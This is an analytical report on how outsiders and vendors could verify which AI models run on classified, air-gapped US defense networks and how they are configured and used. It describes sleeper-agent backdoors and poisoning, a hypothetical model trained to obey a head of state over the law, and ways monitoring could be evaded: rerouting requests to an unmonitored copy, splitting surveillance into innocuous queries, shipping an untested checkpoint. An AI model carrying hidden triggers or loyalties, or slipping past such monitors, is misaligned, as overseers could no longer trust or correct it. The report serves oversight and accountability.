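# Verifying AI models deployed on classified and air-gapped government networks

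## What there is to verify, and why outsiders cannot do it

Verifying an AI model means establishing which model is running on a given machine, how its operators have configured it and how it behaves. Anyone with an account can begin to check these things for a commercial chatbot, but almost nobody can check them for the models that defense and intelligence agencies run on secret networks, which no public auditor can enter. The number of these models is growing. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 1, 2026 announcement from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense), lists eight companies that agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defense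 secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he had given neither Congress nor the public any meaningful details of the testing and safeguards behind these tools.

### The basic terms

A *classified network* is a government computer network that carries secret information and admits only people with a clearance and a need to know. The Pentagon sorts these networks by "impact level". Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 6 as the one for secret data and Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), an executive order, sets three grades of secrecy according to how much a leak could harm national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

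A *clearance* is an agency's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. *Need to know* means that the person requires a particular piece of it for official duties. A separate executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, requires an employee to have both before getting access, and whoever holds the information decides whether the person asking needs it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellites therefore cannot demand another agency's chatbot logs.

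A network has an *air gap* when it has no connection to the internet or other less trusted networks. The glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, CNSS (2015), adds that data may still cross the gap by hand, as when a technician carries a disk across. Some classified networks have no air gap in this strict sense, because encrypted lines join them to other secure sites, but the public cannot access those networks either.

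A model's *weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. They are stored in ordinary files that people can copy, and anyone with a copy and the right hardware can run the model or change it by training it further. The *safety stack* is everything that runs around the weights to keep the model within bounds, such as classifiers, filters, written instructions and monitoring. For example, a filter might block requests for nerve-agent recipes. An administrator can remove such a filter in minutes without changing the weights.

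A *hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. One common kind is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and changing any part of the file, even one weight among a trillion, produces a completely different hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same model by reading their hashes to each other over the phone.

### Four claims behind one word

When an official or a company announces that somebody has "verified" a model, the word can stand for any of four claims:

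1. The weights are those of the *reference version*, the exact model that somebody audited or published.
2. The surrounding instructions and filters are the approved ones.
3. The system behaves as it did in testing.
4. People use it only as permitted.

Suppose an intelligence agency installs a model to summarize intercepted messages. The approved instructions tell the model to refuse any request about a US citizen that does not cite a court order, and a filter catches improper requests that the model misses. In testing, the system refused 99 of 100 improper requests. An inspector now computes the hash of the weights on the agency's server and finds that it matches the reference version, so the first claim is true. The second claim is false because a week earlier an administrator deleted the sentence about court orders and switched off the filter. The third is false because the system now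 answers 90 of the same 100 requests, and the fourth is false because an official is using it to build files on journalists.

A model's behavior in the field can also differ from its behavior in testing even when its weights and filters both match. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models that pass every safety test and misbehave once a particular trigger appears. The fourth claim can be false even when the other three are true, since summarizing protesters' messages is technically the same task as summarizing a foreign army's.

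The usefulness of even the first claim depends on the reference version. A government edition, meaning a version trained, configured or licensed for government users, may differ from the public model on purpose, and outsiders may never learn how. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports, based on contract documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon sought "Mission Models" from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the signed contract does not contain the phrase. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. The matching passage in the later agreement for classified networks has the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The public therefore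 does not know what the reference version is meant to be, and a hash match would prove only that the deployed model is the same as the reference version, even if that version was designed to rarely refuse.

OpenAI's account of that later agreement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), touches on all four claims. The company commits to supplying only models that have had safety training, running and updating the safety stack itself, keeping cleared staff involved, and holding the department to contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It adds that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with those labs, but if its description is right, their deployments depend on the fourth claim alone, which nobody can settle by examining the model.

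### Where ordinary checks stop

A researcher who suspects that a commercial model has changed can send it a few thousand questions and compare the answers with last month's. This takes an account and a connection, and on a classified network the researcher has neither. Government staff can face a similar problem. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one US official complained that even GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, offered no API access, so programs could not send it queries. The official was concerned about productivity, but the lack of an API would also hamper anyone who wanted to run a large test with an ordinary user account.

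Some processors can also help with verification by issuing an *attestation*, a signed statement of what software and data they have loaded. To check the signature, the verifier normally consults services on the public internet, for instance to learn whether the chip's maker has revoked the signing key. A verifier behind an air gap cannot reach those services without special arrangements.

Even if a cleared expert gets in and runs the tests, the results may stay secret. Under Obama's order, officials may classify the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, and anyone who summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the summary. If the expert finds that the model complies with an illegal instruction in one trial out of twenty, that number is probably secret. Officials may also classify a compilation of facts that are harmless individually,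 such as a list of which model version runs at which command. The order tells them to put secrets in a separate addendum where practicable so that the rest can circulate. This allows for an unclassified summary, but the agency decides what goes into it.

Arms inspectors have worked around military secrecy before by measuring something physical. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* cites the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 but could keep the SS-25, a missile with an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. Model weights have no comparable physical signature. The nearest equivalent is a hash, which identifies a file without revealing what the model in it will do. Researchers cannot yet determine that from the weights either, because interpretability,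 the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand, has not produced findings that the field as a whole accepts.

Outsiders may not even know whom to ask. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026 and redesigned the website. That November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the leadership page had shrunk to two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence.

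### Whom a check guards against

A check that works well against one kind of wrongdoer may be useless against another, and there are four kinds to consider.

The vendor might deliver something other than what it sold, or keep quiet about a flaw. A foreign intruder might steal the weights or tamper with them. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned examples in the training data were enough to manipulate a model's output. An insider, someone with legitimate access, might leak the model or quietly turn off a filter. Insiders can also do this kind of harm by accident. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The last possible threat is the executive itself: the president, the departments and the agencies that run the system.

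Washington's recent efforts concentrate on the first three. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (Government Executive, 2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memo that directs officials to work with companies to keep foreign adversaries from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models. The memo also bars unlawful surveillance of Americans, a rule the executive has set for itself. A Senate bill from October, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who can access their weights, report thefts within 72 hours and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. These requirements are sensible if the Pentagon is the potential victim, but they do nothing if the Pentagon, or somebody above it, is the problem.

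The executive is the hardest of the four to check because it controls nearly everything a check would use. It controls the machines. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, after the company had insisted on limits for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An operator that can replace a vendor's model within months can replace a filter overnight. The executive also controls the records, since its systems write the logs and its officials decide who may read them. It controls inspectors' access too, because agency heads run the clearance process and the people under inspection judge the inspector's need to know. The executive also sets the security rules. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards,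 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for all national security systems.

The executive is made up of many people, which has always been a large part of the protection against abuse. An administrator can balk at an order, a lawyer can object, and an analyst can go to an inspector general. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the point that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. An official who wants to spy on political opponents needs analysts to read the messages and clerks to compile the lists, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk. A model altered to serve a few officials could do that work without them.

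The change might be small. Forethought imagines a military system whose developers train it to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. That system would pass every test that did not include such a conflict.

How much weight this deserves is debatable. Forethought was writing in April 2025 about AI that surpasses top human experts, well beyond the systems of the time. But models can already read messages and compile lists, so the lesser version of the worry requires neither a coup nor superhuman AI. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that a leader could not remove some of them alone, such as technically enforced terms of service. That argument looks weaker on a network where the executive owns the hardware and the vendor may not be able to see what happens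 on it.

The opposite objection is that a model that refuses orders hands power to the company that trained it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that people should worry when private corporations settle questions of warfare that belong to the state. The Pentagon took a harder line against Anthropic, arguing that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes". The objection has some merit. An analyst who studies bombs needs a model that will discuss them, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence of anything sinister. But whether a company, Congress or the president sets the limits, somebody still has to be able to verify that they are in place.

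### The case for secrecy, and its limits

Classification is meant to make it less likely that people or foreign nations get hold of government information and use it to do harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. A foreign intelligence service that knew the exact model, instructions and filters in use could rebuild the system from public or stolen weights and practice on it until it found wording that misleads the model. It could then plant that wording in documents that American analysts are likely to feed into the system. A published test report would save it some of this work. Stealing a finished model is also attractive, since Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025. Every extra inspector with access to the weights is one more person who could lose them.

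Under Obama's order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and they should leave it unclassified when they have significant doubt. These limits are hard to enforce. The rule about doubt creates no right that a court can review, and the order's procedure for challenging an improper classification is for people already authorized to hold the information. Outsiders can file Freedom of Information requests, but the pages they receive may be redacted, like OpenAI's. When officials cannot name an earlier date for declassification, the standard term is ten years, which they can extend to 25, and by then the model will be obsolete.

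*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo in which the Pentagon blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission. Its remedy is to have AI help manage classification, which adds another model to verify. A former military official told Vincent in November that without transparency there is a real risk that people will misuse or misapply AI, with security consequences at home and abroad.

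The argument for secrecy is strongest for instructions, filters and lists of weaknesses. It is much weaker for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model now running is the one that evaluators tested. Even that answer could help an enemy infer that a known flaw is still there, but this risk seems small compared with the harm of leaving Congress and the courts with only the executive's word.

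## How a government edition reaches a classified network

Before an analyst on a classified network can query a commercial model, a vendor has to prepare a government edition, a host has to install it on approved machines, someone has to move the files onto the network, and an official has to authorize the system to run. Updates follow the same route. The files change hands several times, and anyone who holds them could pass on a different model from the one they received, deliberately or by mistake.

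### Who runs what in late 2026

Anthropic's model Claude received approval for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Staff used it through Claude Gov, Anthropic's edition for government, and inside Maven, which relies on software from the defense contractor Palantir.

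The arrangement collapsed in the dispute over Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On March 6, 2026, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was September 2, but a tenth of the classified work had still not moved when Emil Michael spoke to Vincent and other reporters on September 10. He expected it to move by the end of the month. In August Anthropic won one lawsuit over its exclusion, and on September 25 it lost another, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

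Several companies have taken Anthropic's place. xAI, now part of SpaceX, made a deal for classified systems in February, OpenAI signed one on February 27, and the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on May 1. Michael said that by September, Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude, and had found xAI's Grok faster than both.

The May list shows which firms have permission to deploy, not which have a model running. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson says some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts, and the department gave no dates for the models' availability. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, so they may mainly host other firms' models. Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released any model by July, as Warren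 pointed out to Hegseth.

These approvals cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. On August 31, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a separate platform at Level 5, which is for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Official descriptions of "ChatGPT Mil", the GenAI.mil edition, may therefore not apply to whatever OpenAI supplies for secret work.

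Access at the intelligence agencies is less clear. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). OpenAI's agreement does not cover the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

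### Preparing the edition

The government editions grew out of contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the records with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to "iterative refinement" of their models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could give them test sets built from military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. A model refined this way may behave quite differently from the public one, and some of the tests that shaped it may be secret.

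At this stage the vendor holds all the files. Its training records show which model it produced, and it can compute a hash of the finished weights before delivery. But training produces many saved versions. A vendor could run its safety tests on the version from March and ship the version from April, after another round of training to reduce refusals. The buyer could not detect this unless the vendor had recorded and shared the hash of the model it tested.

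### Hosting

Who holds the files next depends on the deal. Palantir hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab, runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud deployment. On a classified network, that means data centers reserved for government customers and staffed by people with security clearances.

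A host often has to convert the weights before it can use them. It might round each number to fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips, or split one large file into hundreds of smaller ones. Either step changes the hashes, although rounding usually alters the model's behavior only slightly and splitting does not alter it at all. An inspector who finds a mismatch therefore cannot tell from the hashes alone whether the host did a routine conversion or installed another model. To confirm that it was a conversion, someone would have to repeat it on the original files and get the same result, which requires the host to have kept a record of the conversion.

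The host also decides which model answers. When an analyst types a question into a tool like Maven, the software passes it to whichever model an administrator has named in the settings. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine reports that this takes minutes. The settings file and the server's logs may record the change, but the host's administrators control both.

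People who work with a model for months learn its particular mistakes, so they would probably realize within a day that Grok had replaced Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. Users would be much less likely to notice if the same model had been trained for a few extra hours to stop refusing one kind of request.

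### Crossing the air gap

The best-documented delivery of a frontier model to a government site was at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* said in January 2025 that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the lab. That May, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

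Vox reports that Venado moved to the secure network in August, three months after the briefcases arrived. Until then, scientists had used the model for a wide range of research. If those dates are right, the model probably entered the classified network when the lab moved the whole computer, so a record of what was in the briefcases might not match what was on the machine when it became classified. Anyone who wanted to be sure would have to check the files again after the move.

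A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and a portable drive that fits easily in a briefcase can hold several times that. Locks and guards make it hard for anyone to steal or replace the drive in transit, but they don't show that it held the right model when it was packed. To show that, OpenAI would have to compute a hash of the model before departure and send it to the lab by a separate channel, and the lab would have to recompute the hash on Venado. Neither Vox's account nor the lab's announcement mentions this step, though it may have happened without being reported.

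Files can also enter a classified network without a special convoy. Typically a technician copies them to removable media or sends them through a one-way link, scans them for malware, and logs who moved what and when. The transfer staff have custody during this process. Their log would show each file's name, size, and date of entry, and ideally its hash. The malware scan would not catch a wrong model, because weights are a huge table of numbers and a scanner cannot tell a table that produces a lawful assistant from one that produces an assistant loyal to a particular official.

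### Authorization to operate

An *authorization to operate* is an official's formal decision that the risks of running a system on a given network are acceptable. The official bases this decision on a file that describes the system, its protections and its known weaknesses. By this time the model's weights are on the agency's machines or its host's. The file is the closest thing to an official record of what the agency has agreed to run.

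This record may be of limited use because the review mainly covers information security, such as whether the system could leak secrets or let in an intruder. How often the model refuses improper requests is a matter for behavioral tests before deployment. If the documents identify the model only by a product name, an administrator could also install a new version under the old permission without contradicting the file. Recording the model's hash would fix this, as long as someone updated it every time the model changed.

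The process is also slow. Kahn told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. In June 2026 OpenAI expected to launch on GenAI.mil within weeks (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Even for unclassified work, the launch didn't come until August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

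### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth wants this process to go much faster. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he told the department's AI office to work with vendors so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of their public release. Vendors' ability to meet that deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. He lists testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into statute. He also wants each part of the department to accept other parts' authorizations quickly.

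His reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit, because a military that took a year to approve each model would have worse tools than any adversary that subscribed to current commercial models, and old software also has security holes. ChatGPT's late arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that the 30-day target was still some way off in the summer of 2026.

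The 30-day target is a serious problem for anyone trying to verify the models. Suppose that a vendor releases a new model every two months and the Pentagon replaces the old one within 30 days each time. An audit that starts on release day and takes four months would always finish after the model had left service. Each update must also travel the whole route again, which creates another chance for the wrong files to get in. Staff who handle updates every few weeks will probably check them less carefully than a delivery that arrives with armed guards.

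Hegseth also ordered program managers to build AI systems from replaceable parts, with enough documentation for a third party to install new ones without the main contractor's help. This makes sense after the Anthropic episode, since Michael considers it a mistake that the Pentagon relied on a single model. As a result, the company that built a system may not know when somebody changes the model inside it.

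The "any lawful use" demand also comes from the strategy. Hegseth gave the acquisition office 180 days, which ended on July 8, to put those words into every department contract for AI services. The department must also choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A vendor that writes its own rules into a government edition therefore goes against the buyer's stated policy.

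### How the editions differ from public ones

The usage terms are the best-documented difference. The Pentagon negotiates terms that members of the public have to accept as written. Anthropic loosened its standard terms for national security customers but kept its two bans. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and added limits, which it partly published in its account of the agreement.

The limits have gaps. The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The clause on domestic surveillance, which OpenAI added three days after signing, rules out intentional use and deliberate tracking. Warren has asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which Americans' data turns up in a search for something else.

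The Intercept concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules on surveillance and weapons as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its policies. The published text supports this fairly well for weapons, because it cites the governing directive by date (January 25, 2023). The support is weaker for surveillance, because the text cites "applicable" department directives without dates.

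Much less is public about monitoring. The Intercept found that OpenAI's February 27 contract amendment provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks.

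The Intercept reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A model that did the same would be useless to a targeting cell, so a military edition for that work would have to refuse less, though outsiders cannot tell how much less. Developers usually publish a *system card* with a major public model, which reports how they tested it and what risks they found. No system card or outside audit appears to be public for any edition built for classified networks. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 whether and how the Pentagon's AI office had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts, it did not get a full answer.

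Los Alamos may be a partial exception. The lab describes its model as OpenAI's o3. OpenAI also released o3 to the public and published a system card for it. If the lab's copy is identical to the public one, the card applies to it, but neither the lab nor OpenAI has published a hash that would let anyone confirm this.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The dispute over OpenAI's contract shows how hard it is to find out even what a government edition is supposed to be. Document P00003, which expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, calls for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates." It gives no figure for "minimal" and does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate paper signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

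The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts, not drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When the outlet asked whether this one was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

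Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, then got in touch. He suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure exactly what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped responding. Days afterward, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

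Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the department had proposed the wording, OpenAI had rejected it, and the department had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's version is plausible. Contract lawyers exchange drafts constantly, and a flat denial would be reckless if a court might later force the release of the signed text. But for OpenAI to be right, the Pentagon's records officers must have picked the wrong file, the department must have cleared it for release, and a government lawyer must have vouched for it, all by mistake. Bliss's denial is also narrower than Evans's. It covers one phrase in active contracts, and a contract could require the same thing in other words. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its framing with some care, though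 the documents came from the government. Either party could settle the matter by publishing the signed P00003, but neither did when The Intercept asked. Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses and was prepared to write that into a contract.

### What a matching hash would prove

An inspector who gets into the data center can hash the model's weights and compare the result with the hash in the vendor's delivery record. A match rules out a swap by the host, the courier or an administrator, and it shows that nobody has retrained the model since it arrived. But if the vendor has neither published the reference version nor let an outside auditor examine it, the match proves only that the agency is running the model the vendor sent.

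Outsiders could check more if the model were open-weight, meaning its developer lets anyone download the weights. Michael told CNBC in May that the new agreements included open-source providers, which he called a new effort for the department. If the Pentagon ran such a model unaltered and a trustworthy inspector reported its hash, any researcher could download the same files, confirm that the hash matched and test the model themselves. The instructions and filters around it would still be secret. If the Pentagon had trained the model further on its own data, the hash would no longer match the public one, and outsiders would have to rely on the Pentagon's account of what the extra training did.

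## What the vendor can see after delivery

The company that trained a model is better placed than almost anyone to notice that somebody has altered it. It has the original weights, a record of how the model behaved before delivery, and engineers who know the model well. But it also needs some information from the network where the model runs, such as a hash, a sample of answers or a log of what people asked. Anthropic got almost none of this information, while OpenAI says it has arranged to get much more.

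### Anthropic's arrangement

A good description of Anthropic's arrangement is on the public record because the company sued the Pentagon over its exclusion. It appears in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin relied mainly on sworn statements from Anthropic's own executives. Such statements would normally call for caution, but the government had strong reason to contest these and did not.

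Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values, running safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and making users accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard was a monitor that scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores. The monitor could not block a request or affect an answer, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Lin did not specify who could, but presumably the department or its hosts could, in which case an official auditor might still find the scores useful.

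Once Anthropic handed the model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the prompts or access, alter or shut down that copy. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the department and the cloud providers tested before approving it. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit".

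If an agency had used Claude Gov to sort through Americans' messages in bulk, nothing in the system would have alerted Anthropic. The company would have had to learn of it from a customer, a contractor or a newspaper. Customers do report some problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. But an agency is unlikely to complain when a model fulfills requests it should refuse.

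An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which was one of the few ways the company had to learn what the military was doing with its model. Bot Mutiny describes press reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that he had no objection to that use of Claude. Emil Michael nevertheless cited the question as a reason to exclude the company, and the department treated it as evidence of a threat.

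Even with good evidence of a violation, Anthropic's options would have been poor. It could have protested to the department or the contractor, sued over the contract, or declined to supply the next model, but the copy already on the network would have kept working. Details of a secret operation would probably have been classified, so Anthropic could not have published them.

### OpenAI's arrangement

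OpenAI presents its February 2026 agreement as a solution to this lack of visibility. The agreement requires a cloud deployment, in which the company has "full discretion" over the safety stack and keeps cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says this setup "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system.

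Classifiers would do most of the detection. These are typically smaller models that read prompts and answers and flag the suspicious ones. A classifier could probably catch a request to compile files on 500 named journalists. It would have more trouble with a request whose legality depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a court has approved the surveillance or whether the target is an American. An official could also keep any single request from looking alarming by asking the model to summarize one message at a time and then assembling the files with ordinary database software.

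OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers block a forbidden request or only flag it, or to whom it would report a violation. The lack of a named recipient matters because a cleared researcher who reads a flagged prompt on a secret network has probably just read classified information. The researcher could raise it with the officials who run the system, and perhaps with an inspector general or a congressional committee that handles secrets, but telling an uncleared colleague could be a crime. OpenAI's executives might therefore be unable to see the evidence when they decide whether to confront their customer, unless they hold the right clearances and the department agrees that they need to know.

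OpenAI writes, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms," and adds that it doesn't expect this to happen. Termination would end the department's legal right to use the model, and OpenAI could withdraw its staff and stop sending updates. But termination would not by itself erase the weights from machines inside the classified network. OpenAI does not mention an off switch, and a remote one could not work across an air gap.

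The vendor may not be entirely free to leave, either. On February 24, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Three days later he announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months while the department found a replacement. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time, though Anthropic had offered to help with the move. A vendor that wanted to leave immediately because it had discovered an abuse could expect the same threats.

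### Whether OpenAI's claim can hold on an isolated network

In an ordinary cloud deployment, the vendor or its partner controls the data center that holds the weights. The vendor can log or filter customers' requests, or cut a customer off. If OpenAI's cleared staff administer the servers inside the classified cloud in the same way, much of OpenAI's claim could be true. The staff could hash the weights every morning, read what the classifiers flagged and check that the approved instructions were in place.

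OpenAI's staff would be working on the customer's premises. The classifiers have to run inside the network because secret prompts cannot leave it. An administrator who controls request routing could send some requests to a second copy of the model with no classifiers attached. OpenAI's staff would find out only if they could inspect the routing settings, or if they saw traffic fall and got an honest answer when they asked why.

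When somebody finds a new way around a public chatbot's filters, the vendor can respond within hours. On an air-gapped network, a new classifier has to go through the same transfer and approval as other files, which could take weeks. The most useful training examples, the actual misuses, would also be classified, so OpenAI's engineers could learn from them only by working inside the network on approved hardware.

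Staff access is just as conditional. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which is part of the department, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. OpenAI's staff also depend on the government for their clearances. The department could also decide that they have no need to know about a particular program, and abuses are most likely in programs that few people know about. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI can verify something, but much less plausible that it can do so "independently".

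OpenAI is most confident that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons. It says it is "confident that this cannot happen" because such weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning on the weapon or close to it, which its cloud-only terms rule out. Cloud deployment does make some autonomous weapons impractical, since a drone that loses its radio link cannot reach a model in a data center. But it does not make them all impossible, because a model in the cloud could still choose the target for a drone with a working link.

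The public contract text does little to settle the matter. The passages OpenAI published cover permitted uses, but not who runs the classifiers, who may read the logs or what happens if the department switches something off. The amendment The Intercept obtained has a redacted section on system oversight, which may grant OpenAI everything the company describes or let the department override all of it.

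Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, according to the Northern District of California. He wrote it on the day OpenAI, a rival, replaced his company, so his opinion shouldn't count for much. But OpenAI isn't neutral about its own safeguards either, and nobody without a clearance can check them.

### The government's fear of the vendor

Michael worried instead that the vendor might have too much power over the model. In a memo dated March 2, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

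The government dropped its claim about mid-operation sabotage during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off. His next declaration, a week later, dealt only with updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The point about drift was also wrong for a deployed copy, because its weights stay the same until somebody replaces them.

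The remaining concern was the next version of the model. A vendor could make it a sleeper agent that gave slightly worse answers whenever it saw some cue, such as the name of a country or a weapon. Evaluators who tested it with realistic military tasks would miss this unless one of the tasks happened to contain the cue. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate and had not claimed that its audit of existing Anthropic technology found any wrongdoing. She was right about the evidence before her, but the department has good engineering reasons to worry.

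The worry about hidden triggers applies to every vendor the Pentagon might use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If it can't rule out a hidden trigger in Claude, it can't rule one out in ChatGPT or Grok either, so it would still have to trust the vendor if it changed suppliers.

Vendors also build in behavior openly. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's explanation that training on broad principles gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The department knows about this training, but neither it nor Anthropic can list in advance every order that a model trained this way might refuse. An officer who needs a tool to work the first time could reasonably find this disturbing even if he trusted the company completely.

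### Two statutes, two rulings

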